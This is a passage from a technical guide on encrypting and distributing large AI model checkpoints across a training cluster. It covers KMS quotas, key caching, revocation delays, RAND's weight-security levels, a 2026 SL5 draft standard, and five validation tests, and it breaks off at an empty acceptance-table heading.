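In pattern B, the agent cuts the requests by a factor of eight, and the burst takes 52 seconds at 10,000 requests a second or about five minutes at 1,800. In pattern A, it saves no requests, because the eight processes on a host hold different parts of the model and open eight different files. Each file's key is also in use on 255 other hosts, but the agent cannot reach them. Branch keys solve this problem because all eight files depend on the same branch key. The whole cluster then makes 4,096 calls in either pattern, which take 0.4 seconds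 at 10,000 a second or 2.3 seconds at 1,800.

The KMS quota hardly matters if one leader host unwraps the 128 data keys and sends the plaintext keys to the other hosts. Unwrapping takes a fraction of a second, and the plaintext keys total 4,096 bytes. Even with an external key manager on Google Cloud, limited to 100 requests a second, unwrapping would take only a little over a second.

The leader must send the keys over an encrypted connection and verify the identity of each host that receives them, because the network that carries training traffic may not be encrypted. In pattern A, the leader can send each host only the eight keys that host needs. The KMS log records only one host opening the checkpoint, not the 4,095 others that receive keys, so the leader has to keep its own log of which keys it sent to which hosts.

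The job also needs a plan for a leader that fails before it has sent the keys. Having a second leader take over adds 128 KMS calls. This is safer than having every process call the KMS itself, which in pattern B would turn one failed host into a burst of 4.2 million requests.

**A leader that decrypts the weights and sends them to the other hosts** keeps the data keys on one host. The other hosts need neither a data key nor permission to use the root key. They receive the weights in plaintext, so their connection to the leader needs as much protection as one that carries keys.

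One host is too slow to do this alone. Suppose its network connection carries 50 GB a second. Reading the 512 GB checkpoint would take about ten seconds, and decrypting it on 64 cores at 2 GB a second each would take four seconds. Sending 4 GB to each of the 32,768 processes would then take about 44 minutes.

The 16 hosts that together hold one full copy of the model can split the work evenly. Each of their 128 processes unwraps one data key and decrypts one file, which still takes 128 KMS calls in all. Each process then sends its weights to the process that holds the same part in the next copy, and that process passes them on. If every process forwards data as it arrives, each host receives and sends 32 GB, which takes under a second at 50 GB a second, plus the delay along the chain. Real networks will be slower, and one slow host in a chain of 256 delays all those after it, so a branching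 tree may work better.

With this version, the cluster also reads 512 GB from storage instead of 131 TB, and in pattern A moving the data takes far longer than fetching the keys. An operator who builds the distribution system to save storage traffic gets the reduction in KMS calls without extra work.

At ordinary quotas, pattern A needs at most a per-process cache unless the KMS is slow. The main options for pattern B are a key agent with branch keys, which keeps a record of every host, and a leader, which needs no database. A plain key agent is a reasonable first step where the quota is 100,000 requests a second, since pattern B's requests would then clear in about five seconds.

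### Spreading out refreshes

A training process usually needs a data key only while it loads a checkpoint, so it can discard the key afterwards. But inference servers may reopen shard files all day, and a key agent may hold a branch key for as long as the job runs. Their keys expire and need refreshing.

If 4,096 such hosts start together and each keeps 128 data keys for exactly one hour, all the keys expire together, and the KMS receives 524,288 requests at once every hour. These take 52 seconds to clear at 10,000 requests a second and almost five minutes at 1,800. Single-flight loading and the hierarchical keyring's ten-second warning do not prevent this, because they coordinate threads within a process, not hosts in a cluster.

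Randomised expiry does prevent it. Each host picks a random lifetime for each key instead of a fixed one. If the lifetimes fall evenly between 48 and 60 minutes, the first refreshes spread over 12 minutes:

refresh rate = 524,288 requests / 720 seconds ≈ 728 a second

This is below every AWS quota. Each host picks a new lifetime after each refresh, so the refresh times drift further apart and the rate settles at about 160 requests a second. With branch keys, the same hosts would refresh 4,096 keys an hour, and the first round would come to about six requests a second.

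The random part should only shorten the lifetime, so that no host keeps a key past the limit the operator chose. The AWS Encryption SDK needs no special support for this. A program sets the maximum age when it creates a caching manager, and the cache limit when it creates a hierarchical keyring, so each process can pass a slightly different number:

```
ttl = 3600 * random(0.8, 1.0)
```

This line gives all the keys in a process the same lifetime, so the spread comes from differences between processes. Keys that a process fetched together still expire together, but this matters little when each process has at most 128 of them.

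The shortest lifetime must also exceed the time the host needs to load the checkpoint. If keys expire after five minutes and the load takes seven, some processes will request keys a second time while others are still waiting for their first.

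## Which hosts can decrypt, and for how long

A cache saves key requests by leaving plaintext keys in memory. The security cost depends on how many hosts hold a usable key and for how long, so a simple way to compare designs is

key-host-hours = hosts holding a usable key × hours they hold it

For the 4,096 hosts in the running example:

- Erasing the keys after a 10-minute load gives 4,096 × 1/6, or about 683 key-host-hours.
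- Caching the keys for one hour gives 4,096.
- Keeping an intermediate key for a 24-hour job gives 98,304.

Ten minutes is a round figure for a pattern B load at 10,000 key requests a second.

The example cluster restarts nine or ten times a day, which raises the first two figures to about 6,400 and 38,600 key-host-hours a day. A copy of one host's memory taken at a random moment has about a 6.5% chance of containing usable keys if hosts erase them after loading, a 39% chance with a one-hour cache, and a 100% chance with a key that lasts the whole job.

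A short TTL for cached data keys works well against brief exposures such as a crash dump or a stolen virtual machine snapshot. The AWS Security Blog describes the TTL as a security control because a shorter one narrows the window in which a memory dump reveals a key. But an attacker who controls a host for an afternoon will probably be there for a restart and can take the keys then, whatever the TTL.

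Key-host-hours also leave out hosts that have permission to request a key but have none cached. Such a host can get a key at any time, but the request appears in the KMS log and the operator can withdraw the permission. A host with a cached key can keep decrypting without a new log entry, even after the operator withdraws its permission.

### How many checkpoints each key opens

A host with the key to one shard file poses less risk than a host with the key to a whole training run. The table therefore multiplies key-host-hours by the number of checkpoints a host's keys can open. It assumes the job saves a checkpoint every 40 minutes and keeps each one for a day, so 36 exist at any time.

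| What each host holds | Hosts | Time held | Key-host-hours | Checkpoints opened | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 data keys, on only the 16 hosts that decrypt and pass on the weights | 16 | 10 minutes | 2.7 | 1/16 | 0.2 |
| 8 data keys (pattern A) | 4,096 | 10 minutes | 683 | 1/16 | 43 |
| All 128 data keys (pattern B) | 4,096 | 10 minutes | 683 | 1 | 683 |
| All 128 data keys, cached | 4,096 | 1 hour | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 |
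| The run's intermediate key | 4,096 | 24 hours | 98,304 | 36 | 3.5 million |

The last row overstates the danger somewhat, because checkpoints from the same day of training are nearly alike and a thief gains little from the 35th. But it also leaves out some of the danger, because a stolen intermediate key can decrypt checkpoints written after the theft, until the operator replaces the key. Someone who steals it on Monday can decrypt Friday's better model, which a stolen data key would not allow.

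### The objection that the hosts hold the weights anyway

An attacker who controls a training host can already copy plaintext weights from its memory, so a cached key might seem to give them nothing new.

An attacker who controls an inference server with all 512 GB in memory can take the weights without the data keys, provided the attacker can send that much data out. On a training cluster, the keys often expose more than a host's memory does, because most hosts hold only part of the model. In pattern B, each host has 32 GB of weights in memory, one sixteenth of the checkpoint, but its 128 data keys decrypt all of it. If the cluster held a single copy of the model, split evenly, each host would have only 125 MB, and a key for the whole checkpoint would decrypt 4,096 times as much. An attacker could still assemble the model from memory, but would need to control 16 hosts holding different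 parts in pattern B, or all 4,096 hosts if there were no replicas.

Keys can also stay on a host after the weights are gone. An evaluation host might load a model, test it for 20 minutes and unload it. With a one-hour cache, the keys remain for another 40 minutes, during which the scheduler might give the host to a different team.

Even a host that holds a full copy of the model has only one version in memory. If it also holds the run's intermediate key, an attacker who compromises the host gets the run's other checkpoints too.

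Some programs hold keys for weights they don't need. A leader that sends out keys has all 128, although its own processes may need only eight. If the operator installs a key agent on every machine from one standard image, login nodes and data-preparation machines could also fetch checkpoint keys, and they usually have more users and looser rules than training hosts.

### What a thief needs besides the key

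A data key is useless without the ciphertext it decrypts, so the harm from a stolen key depends on where the operator keeps copies of the encrypted checkpoint, including backups, replicas in other regions and files left on local disks. People tend to guard these copies less carefully because a copy is harmless without its key.

A key's small size matters most where the operator restricts outgoing traffic. A 2024 report by RAND, a US research organization, recommended such limits to protect model weights from theft. In one of its examples, researchers can run any code on a server that stores the weights, but the server sends out at most 400 KB an hour. At that rate, copying the 512 GB checkpoint would take 146 years. Copying a 32-byte key would take less than a second, and all 128 data keys 37 seconds.

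A tighter output limit would not stop a key from leaking. RAND suggested keeping a year's output below 1% of the size of the weights. It also advised treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a thief could reduce them to 4 bits each or find part of the model useful. For the example checkpoint, this limits output to about 58 KB an hour, which is still enough to leak a 32-byte key in two seconds.

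A traffic limit protects the ciphertext if every copy is behind it, because an attacker who sends out a key then has no ciphertext to decrypt with it. But an attacker can decrypt a backup stored outside the limit with only the key and access to the backup's storage account. RAND's experts disagreed about traffic limits in general. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously hinder legitimate work.

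### Revocation takes at least the remaining TTL

Hosts can keep using cached keys after the operator disables the root key. Once the KMS has applied the change, the time until the last well-behaved host stops using its key is

revocation delay ≥ longest remaining TTL on any host

With a one-hour TTL, hosts can keep decrypting for a full hour after the operator disables the root key, if that happens just after a restart. If the hosts keep an intermediate key for a 24-hour job, they can keep decrypting for a day. S3's bucket-level keys cause a similar delay in cutting off access, but AWS does not publish its length. These limits do not apply to an attacker who has already copied a key, against whom only re-encryption helps.

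The TTL limits the delay only if the cache enforces it even when the KMS stops responding. NICE Actimize built its one-hour key caches on Caffeine, an open-source Java library, using its `refreshAfterWrite` setting. This setting reloads an old key in the background when a thread next requests it. If the reload fails, Caffeine logs the error and keeps the old key.

If the root key is disabled, every reload fails, so a cache that has only a refresh time can keep returning the old data key until the process ends. The one-hour refresh time therefore does not limit how long a host can decrypt. The AWS Security Blog's post gives a refresh time for these caches but no separate expiry time. Idle keys also stay in memory, because Caffeine reloads a key only when a thread requests it. A process that runs for 24 hours can hold an idle key for that whole time.

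Developers of the database Apache Cassandra ran into the same effect with user permissions. They reported that Caffeine 2.3.5 could return an old value when updates failed repeatedly, so their authorization cache might keep granting old permissions while its reloads were failing. They classed this as a low-severity privilege-escalation bug and fixed it.

Setting `expireAfterWrite` as well fixes this in Caffeine by stopping the cache from returning a key after a fixed age. For example, a cache could refresh keys after 45 minutes and expire them after 60. Hosts could then keep decrypting during a KMS outage of up to 15 minutes, and disabling the root key would take effect within an hour.

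A cache can do better if it distinguishes a refusal from a fault:

```
on_refresh_failure(id, error):
    if error is "access denied" or "key disabled":
        erase(cache[id].key)
        delete cache[id]
    else:                     # timeout, throttling, network fault
        keep cache[id] until its expiry time, then erase it
```

With this rule, the operator can refresh keys very often without making the cluster fragile. Suppose each of the 4,096 hosts holds one intermediate key, refreshes it every minute and expires it after an hour. The KMS receives about 68 requests a second, which is under 4% of even a CloudHSM key store's quota and costs about $18 a day. Disabling the root key takes effect on healthy hosts in about a minute, yet hosts can keep decrypting through a KMS outage of nearly an hour. The expiry time is still necessary, because an attacker who can cut a host off from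 the KMS could otherwise keep its key usable indefinitely.

Disabling the root key also prevents the training job from getting new data keys for its next checkpoint and from reloading after its next failure. The job keeps running because its weights are already in memory, but if it saves every 40 minutes, it would soon have no recent checkpoint to return to. The operator can avoid this by isolating the suspect hosts from the network, re-wrapping the data keys under a new root key for the healthy hosts, and only then disabling the old root key. One of the tests in the next section is a drill that measures how long this takes.

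### Reducing the exposure

By default, training hosts should erase data keys after loading a checkpoint. This adds almost no key requests, because cached data keys rarely help at the next restart.

The erasure needs some care. The single-flight function in the previous section will not return an expired key, but it never deletes one either. A small background task fixes this:

```
every 10 seconds:
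    with lock:
        for id in copy_of_keys(cache):
            if now >= cache[id].expiry:
                erase(cache[id].key)
                delete cache[id]
```

A thread that is still decrypting needs its own copy of the key, because the task could otherwise wipe the key halfway through a file. The thread erases its copy when it finishes.

If the loader is written in a language that cannot reliably overwrite keys in memory, it can unwrap the data key and decrypt the checkpoint in a separate helper program that exits when the load is done. The operator should also turn off crash dumps and swapping to disk for that program, since either could leave the key on disk after the program exits.

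A shorter TTL suits hosts that reopen files all day, such as inference servers. It shortens the revocation delay but does not reduce key-host-hours on a host that keeps refreshing, because that host always has a valid key. The number of refresh requests it adds depends on how many keys each host holds.

| Keys on each of 4,096 hosts | TTL | Average KMS requests a second | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
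| 128 data keys | 1 hour | 146 | $38 |
| 128 data keys | 15 minutes | 583 | $151 |
| 1 intermediate key | 1 hour | 1.1 | $0.29 |
| 1 intermediate key | 15 minutes | 4.6 | $1.18 |

The main drawback of a short TTL is a closer dependence on the KMS, unless the cache separates refusals from faults as described above.

Using one intermediate key per checkpoint removes most of the danger in the table's last row. A host still makes one KMS call per load, but a stolen key opens one checkpoint instead of every checkpoint in the run. Together with erasing the key after the load, this cuts the product of key-host-hours and checkpoints from 3.5 million to 683. The operator has to create 36 intermediate keys a day and keep their wrapped copies safe, and a host can no longer use a cached key to open the next checkpoint after a restart.

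The operator can label each of these keys with its checkpoint's step number, so the key policy can again treat checkpoints differently. Deleting a checkpoint also becomes more reliable. Once the operator has destroyed every wrapped copy of the checkpoint's intermediate key, including those in database backups, and the hosts have dropped their own copies of the key, any forgotten copy of the ciphertext is unreadable.

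A cluster that reads in pattern A could use 16 intermediate keys per checkpoint, one for each group of eight shard files. Each host would still make one KMS call but would hold a key to only the 32 GB it needs, which limits what a memory dump could expose. A host with permission for all 16 keys could still request the other 15, though each request would appear in the KMS log. If the operator later divides the model differently, hosts may need several of the keys.

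**Separating storage and key permissions** makes a stolen key or credential less useful. Training hosts normally need both permissions, because they download the ciphertext and unwrap the keys themselves. A download service could instead read the bucket and pass each host the files it needs, so that the hosts' credentials cannot read the bucket. In the example, that service would have to transfer 131 TB at every restart, which makes it a large system to build for this purpose alone.

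Simpler measures give part of the benefit. A bucket policy can accept requests only from the cluster's own network, so stolen credentials can't be used to read the bucket from elsewhere. The job scheduler can grant hosts read access only while they load the checkpoint. Engineers' everyday accounts should not have permission both to read the checkpoint and to decrypt it.

**Releasing keys only to hosts that prove their software state** addresses the case in which an attacker has modified a host. The method, called remote attestation, works in four steps:

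1. As the host starts, its hardware records a hash, a short fingerprint, of each piece of software that it loads.
2. The hardware signs the hashes together with a new public key and a random number from the key service. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old proof.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the key service encrypts the data key to the host's public key and sends it.

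Every software update changes the hashes that attestation checks. If the operator forgets to approve a new version, the updated hosts cannot load the checkpoint at the next restart, and the whole job stops. Attestation covers only the software that the hardware measured, so a key agent should be part of that software and should not pass keys to programs outside it. If approved software has a flaw, an attacker can still exploit it after the check and take the key from memory.

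### What RAND and governments recommended in 2024

In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), US and allied security agencies tell operators to encrypt model weights at rest and keep the keys in an HSM for "later on-demand decryption". They do not limit how long a host may keep a key after decryption. They also call for a way to block suspected users immediately, which is impossible if a user has access to a cache holding a key with an hour left before it expires.

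RAND's report, published the same year, was more detailed. It drew on interviews with about 30 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main requirements for encryption and keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and on untrusted networks |
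| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | At least 256-bit encryption, with all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights and for the keys that protect them |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | The key to the weights exists only inside protected hardware |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights stay on an isolated network or in devices like HSMs, and nobody can recover a lost key |

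Envelope encryption with a cloud KMS and 256-bit data keys meets the encryption requirements up to SL2. None of the requirements for storing weights limits how long a host can keep a key in memory. A separate list of controls from RAND includes hardware-based encryption of stored weights, but it does not cover key caching either.

At SL3, RAND says that machines storing weights or keys should not share hardware with less secure programs or with other organizations. Read strictly, this applies to every host that caches a data key, and it would favor keeping the root key in a rented HSM over AWS's shared HSMs. That choice can make caching more necessary because a CloudHSM key store has a low, fixed quota. An operator aiming for SL3 therefore has a strong reason to use one intermediate key per host.

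SL3 also requires that no more than 20 people can copy the weights. An operator who follows this limit should count everyone who can both read the encrypted files and unwrap their keys.

SL4 is much harder to reconcile with the designs described so far. It requires confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine cannot read. The key to the weights must be generated inside this area and stay there. Taken literally, that rules out key agents in ordinary memory, leaders that send keys to other hosts, and data keys generated by the KMS. A key that never leaves one processor cannot open a checkpoint on thousands of hosts, so a cluster would need to treat many processors as one protected area or re-encrypt the weights separately for each.

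RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production use. GPU versions at the time did not protect against physical attacks.

The rule against recovering lost keys at SL5 conflicts with ordinary good practice. Most operators keep backups of their key tables and disable a root key long before deleting it, so that they don't lose a model by mistake. RAND accepted the risk of losing a model at SL5, its highest level, because a recovery system gives attackers another way in. It also said that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time.

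### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group, wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft, is dated March 2026 and became public in May. The draft mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

The draft places every system with direct access to the weights in an isolated network, a "Weight Enclave", with a physical cap on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap relies on models being much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Keys are small enough to fit under the cap, so the draft relies on other measures to protect them.

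Each AI accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that runs the model, must keep the keys that protect its data in its own secure component, where the host computer can't read them. Data arrives encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything. In the running example, this would reduce the hosts' key-host-hours to zero, because the keys would be on 32,768 accelerators instead.

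This rule would prevent the use of a key cache in host memory. The KMS would then receive as many requests as it would if each process had its own data-key cache, unless each accelerator held an intermediate key. The draft does not discuss these request rates.

Accelerators must also support remote attestation, so that whoever sends them sensitive data can first check their identity and firmware. The draft requires two people to approve privileged operations, with emphasis on those that involve protected models or their keys. Because a cluster cannot easily wait for two people at every restart, it is probably most practical to require their approval for the job's software and key permissions, and for any change to the key policy.

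The draft leaves many details of key management open. It sets a validation level for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings but defers to existing frameworks for other uses of cryptography. It gives no TTL for data keys and lets each organization set the size of the traffic cap.

Available chips do not yet meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on protected hardware in the host's CPU for memory isolation and code verification, rather than controlling these functions themselves. The security claims for commercial chips also exclude physical attacks, and current systems cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to work with chip makers early in the design process, because such features take years to develop. They list whether suitable accelerators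 will be available in time as an open question.

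## Testing the system before relying on it

The request counts and revocation delays so far are calculations, and one incorrect loader setting can make them off by a factor of a thousand. Five tests check them on the real cluster before it handles real weights. Each test uses a checkpoint of random numbers, split into the same 128 files of 4 GB and protected by a root key used for nothing else.

The expected results below assume the following design. The cluster reads in pattern B, where every process opens every file, and the KMS accepts 10,000 requests a second. A key agent on each host fetches one intermediate key per checkpoint. Training hosts erase their keys after the load. Inference servers keep the intermediate key, refresh it every minute and stop using it an hour after the last successful refresh. An operator with a different design should recalculate the numbers with the formulas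 in the earlier sections.

### Test 1: a cold restart at full size

The operator empties every cache and starts all 32,768 processes at once, then records the successful unwraps, the refused requests and the time from the first request to the last key.

On AWS, the test should run from a separate account with the same quota as the production account, so that a faulty loader doesn't use up the production jobs' quota. The operator should also create the test root key well in advance, because calls may fail with a NotFoundException until the new key has spread through the service. According to AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*, this usually happens within a few seconds but can take several minutes.

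CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, has a SuccessfulRequest metric that counts successful cryptographic requests for each root key and operation, according to AWS's *Monitor KMS keys with Amazon CloudWatch*. The page lists throttling metrics only for CloudHSM and external key stores, so with an ordinary root key the loader has to log throttled requests itself. It should log every attempt, because AWS notes that some of its SDKs retry automatically, and the loader may otherwise record one slow call when the KMS received four requests.

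The expected result is 4,096 successful Decrypt calls and no refusals. At 10,000 requests a second, the KMS can answer them all in under half a second. A higher count usually identifies the fault:

| Successful Decrypt calls | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | The design works as intended |
| 32,768 | Each process fetches the intermediate key itself, or the agent lacks single-flight loading |
| 524,288 | The agent sends every data key to the KMS instead of unwrapping it with the intermediate key |
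| 4,194,304 | Nothing shares keys, or the loader creates a new cache for every file |

A trial on two hosts can reveal the same faults, because the counts shrink in proportion to the number of hosts. It can't reveal throttling, however, because sixteen processes that each send one request at a time, at 10 milliseconds per request, reach only 1,600 requests a second.

The operator should count management calls as well. On Google Cloud, the default allowance for read operations, such as looking up a key's details, is only 600 a minute. If every process made one such call before unwrapping, the cluster would make 55 times as many calls as it is allowed in a minute.

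### Test 2: the same restart with a low quota

A restart that never reaches the quota does not test the retry code, so the operator has to repeat the restart with a quota that the cluster is certain to exceed. For 4,096 agents, a quota of 100 requests a second is low enough.

Lowering the real quota is awkward. AWS customers must open a support case to reduce a quota. Google customers can do it themselves, and the new limit takes effect immediately, according to Google Cloud's *Monitor and adjust Cloud KMS quotas*. But Google still serves most requests above a limit when it has spare capacity, so the test might produce no refusals. Azure Managed HSM has no quota to lower.

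A stand-in server avoids these problems. It holds the test checkpoint's intermediate key, answers the first 100 unwrap requests each second, and refuses the rest. It should return the provider's exact error, because a loader may handle different errors differently. AWS KMS sends its throttling error with HTTP status 400, which usually means the request itself is faulty. Retry code written for status 429 may treat the throttling error as permanent and stop the job.

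If the stand-in server accepts 100 requests a second, 4,096 agents need at least 41 seconds to get the key. If each refused agent retries after a random wait whose upper limit doubles from 1 second to a cap of 16, all of them should have the key after about a minute. The server's log should contain about 100 accepted requests for nearly every second until only the last few hundred agents remain.

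The test has failed if the log shows tall spikes of requests separated by gaps with no requests, or if some agents give up. The spikes mean that the agents are retrying on the same schedule. With fixed waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, only 600 agents would have the key after 31 seconds. Agents can give up because five retries with random waits last about 15 seconds on average, and by then the server has answered only about 1,600 of the 4,096 agents.

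### Test 3: a revocation drill

The drill measures how long hosts can keep decrypting after the operator withdraws permission. It uses the inference-server setting, in which hosts keep the intermediate key.

1. Every host runs a small probe that asks the key agent to open a piece of the test checkpoint every 10 seconds and logs the result.
2. One control host sends its unwrap requests straight to the KMS, with no cache.
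3. The operator removes the hosts' permission to decrypt and notes the time.
4. After at least 90 minutes, the operator lists the last successful decryption on every host.

The control host separates the KMS's own delay from the cache's, because providers do not apply key and permission changes instantly. AWS estimates that they usually take a few seconds and sometimes minutes, as with its other changes. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency* explains that a disabled key version typically stays usable for up to a minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours, while a change to a user's permissions takes effect within seconds. An operator on Google Cloud should therefore remove the permission first and then disable the key.

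If the control host can still decrypt after several minutes, the hosts probably have permission from a second source. On AWS, a key policy, a policy attached to the role and a grant (a separate permission attached to one root key) can each allow decryption, so removing one may not revoke access.

In the running example, each agent should be refused at its next refresh and erase the key. Every host should stop decrypting within about 75 seconds of the change, allowing up to 60 for the refresh, 10 for the probe and a few for the KMS. If a host is still decrypting after 90 minutes, its cache does not enforce the expiry time, and the drill has failed even if the other 4,095 stopped on time. If a host stops only after about an hour, its cache enforces the expiry time but does not erase the key on refusal. A ten-minute drill would catch that second fault, but it would not show whether the host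 ever stops.

The operator should then repeat the drill with permission restored and the hosts' network access to the KMS blocked. This time the hosts should keep working for 59 to 60 minutes and then stop. If they stop within a minute, the agent is treating a network fault as a refusal, and a short KMS outage would take down every server that needs to reopen a file.

AWS does not publish how long S3 keeps using a cached bucket-level key after a role loses its key permission, but with server-side encryption, the same drill gives a rough estimate. The operator leaves the storage permission in place and notes when S3 starts refusing downloads. The estimate may not hold later, because AWS can change the caching period without notice.

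**Recovery under time pressure.** The second half of the drill times the previous section's response to a suspected break-in, from isolating a few hosts to disabling the old root key. Re-wrapping the intermediate keys of the 36 stored checkpoints takes 36 KMS calls, or well under a second. People will spend most of the measured time deciding which hosts to isolate, approving the new key policy and checking that nothing still needs the old root key. The whole sequence should take less than 40 minutes, the interval between checkpoint saves. If it takes longer, then in a real incident a save will fail or the old root key will stay enabled.

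### Test 4: comparing two logs

After a full load, the operator compares the KMS log with the record of who read the files. On AWS, CloudTrail can provide both. It logs KMS calls by default, but the operator has to turn on logging of S3 file reads, which costs extra.

Before the load, the operator should check that the KMS log is complete. AWS lets customers exclude KMS events from a trail (CloudTrail's term for a stream of log files), and CloudTrail cannot recover skipped events. Some teams exclude KMS events because they can make up a large part of the CloudTrail bill. The setting covers all KMS events or none. A `PutEventSelectors` log entry with `kms.amazonaws.com` among the excluded sources shows when someone changed the setting.

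S3 server access logs suit this test badly because records can arrive late, twice or not at all, according to AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging*. CloudTrail delivers file reads about every 5 minutes and KMS events about every 15, according to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, so waiting half an hour after the load before checking its logs should be enough.

Raw read counts are hard to compare because one process may read a file in several ranges, so the operator should first reduce the storage log to distinct pairs of host and file. Each host's session needs its own name to identify the host in the log, since all the hosts use the same role and may share a network address.

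In the running example, the storage log should contain 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 pairs, and the KMS log should contain 4,096 unwraps. This 128-to-1 ratio is normal because each intermediate key opens all 128 files. Without a shared key or a cache, the KMS log would have at least one entry for every pair.

The useful check is whether the same hosts appear in both logs:

- **A host that read files but never unwrapped a key** either never decrypted them or got a key from somewhere else. In this design, that could mean a key written to a shared disk. Where a leader sends out the keys, it is normal for 4,095 hosts, and the operator has to compare them with the leader's own log.
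- **A host that unwrapped a key but read no files** deserves more suspicion. It may be decrypting a copy of the checkpoint from outside the bucket, such as a backup. It could also be a login node with a key agent that nobody meant to install.

To check that the comparison works, a tester should unwrap the test key from one extra machine without reading any files. If that machine does not appear in the results, the comparison is not working.

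Denied requests need separate attention when the root key belongs to another AWS account, such as one that a security team runs. AWS records successful requests in both accounts but records a denied request only in the log of the account that made it, so the security team would not see failed attempts by outside accounts in its own log.

Bucket Keys weaken the test because the KMS log entries then identify the bucket rather than individual files. The operator can still compare roles across the two logs, but not hosts or files.

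### Test 5: searching memory and disks for a known key

The fifth test checks that hosts erase their keys. The tester unwraps the test checkpoint's intermediate key and data keys on a separate machine, records their bytes, and searches a training host for those bytes during and after a load.

A 32-byte random value is easy to search for, because it will not occur by chance. But a key can sit in memory in more than one form:

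- the 32 raw bytes, which also appear at the start of the longer table that AES computes from a key;
- the same bytes with each group of four reversed, as some AES software stores them;
- 44 characters of Base64 text, left over from the KMS's reply.

If the library derives a separate key for each file, the tester should search for the derived keys too, since each one can decrypt a file.

The tester searches for the key in memory, swap, and crash dumps. A debugging tool such as `gcore` copies the memory of every process, including the key agent and any helper programs, to a file. The tester also copies the swap partition or file, if the host has one. To check for crash dumps, the tester kills a loader halfway through decryption, with the host's normal settings, and looks for any file that the system wrote. The search should run on another machine, because the search program holds the key in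 its own memory and would otherwise find that copy.

During the load, the search must find the intermediate key in the agent's memory and data keys in the training processes. If it finds neither, the search method is broken, and finding no keys afterwards is not evidence that they are gone. A minute after the load, the search should find no key in any form. An inference server keeps the intermediate key on purpose, so there the search should still find that key, but only in the agent's memory.

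If the search finds the key in a training process after the load, the usual cause is a programming language that leaves copies behind, and the simplest fix is the separate helper program described earlier. Finding the key in swap or a crash dump is worse, because the key can stay on disk long after its TTL. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds the key, because it covers only the hosts and moments sampled. The tester should therefore repeat the search on several hosts and after any change to the loader or the host's software.

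### Per-minute metrics and per-second quotas

An operator who watches only the provider's quota graph during these tests can miss serious throttling, because AWS reports quota use by the minute but throttles by the second.

If 32,768 processes each send one request in the same second, as in pattern A, the load is more than three times a quota of 10,000 requests a second. Averaged over a minute, it is 546 requests a second, so the graph shows about 5% of the quota. AWS warns that customers can be throttled at well under 100%, especially if traffic comes in bursts.

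AWS suggests starting with an alarm at 80% of the quota. With a quota of 10,000 requests a second, reaching that threshold takes 480,000 requests within one minute, or 48 seconds of continuous use at the limit. Even in a region with a quota of 100,000, an uncached pattern B load would not trigger the alarm, because it keeps KMS at its limit for only 42 seconds and the graph peaks at 70%. Retries would raise that figure if AWS includes refused requests in it, but an operator should not depend on that.

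CloudTrail's sample KMS entries give the time to the second, so the operator can count the Decrypt entries for each second after the load finishes. For Pattern A at a quota of 10,000, the count would be 10,000 in each of the first three seconds and 2,768 in the fourth. For a live warning, the loader has to report refusals as they happen.

Azure Key Vault has a milder version of the problem. Microsoft publishes the vault's metrics by the minute but enforces its limits over ten-second periods. If the limit is 1,000 operations per ten seconds, a burst of 2,000 within one period is twice the limit but only a third of the 6,000 the vault allows in a minute.

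Google Cloud largely removed the mismatch in February 2026, when it began reporting each quota over the same period it uses for enforcement. Google scheduled its old metrics for retirement on 31 August 2026, so any alarm that still uses them needs replacing. Under soft enforcement, a project can exceed its limit for months without an error and then have requests refused when capacity runs short, so an alarm on usage gives earlier warning than an alarm on errors.

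### Errors to expect and alarms to set

| Service | Error above the limit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, ordinary root key | ThrottlingException, HTTP 400 | Any refusal in the loader's log, with 80% of the quota as a backstop |
| AWS KMS, CloudHSM key store | ThrottlingException, HTTP 400 | CloudHSMKeyStoreThrottle above zero |
| AWS KMS, external key store | ThrottlingException, or KMSInvalidStateException if the outside key manager is too slow | ExternalKeyStoreThrottle or XksProxyErrors above zero |
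| Google Cloud KMS | RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED, HTTP 429 | Usage near the limit, and any refusal |
| Azure Key Vault | HTTP 429 | Saturation above 75%, latency above 1,000 ms, or any refusal |
| Azure Managed HSM | None for throttling; responses probably slow down | Average latency above 1,000 ms over five minutes |

Microsoft's *Configure Azure Key Vault alerts* gives the Key Vault thresholds for saturation and latency, and its *Configure Managed HSM alerts* gives the Managed HSM threshold. Microsoft also recommends an alarm for when Key Vault availability drops below 100%, but says that long-running operations currently count as outages.

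When another service calls the KMS for the customer, a throttling error may look different. Redshift Spectrum, an AWS tool that queries files in S3, can return HTTP 503 with the message "SlowDown", which a team would miss if it searched its logs only for ThrottlingException. An external key store also needs an alarm for the expiry date of the certificate that secures its connection. If the certificate expires, nobody can open any checkpoint encrypted under its keys until someone renews it.

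Two other alarms are worth setting on AWS. The first tracks the number of Decrypt calls on the checkpoint's root key. If a restart produces far more than the 4,096 from the first test, a software update has probably broken the cache. According to AWS, CloudWatch can also model a key's normal traffic and flag departures from it. The second alarm fires when someone tries to use a root key that is waiting for deletion, so the operator can find a forgotten checkpoint before the key is deleted.

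### Acceptance table

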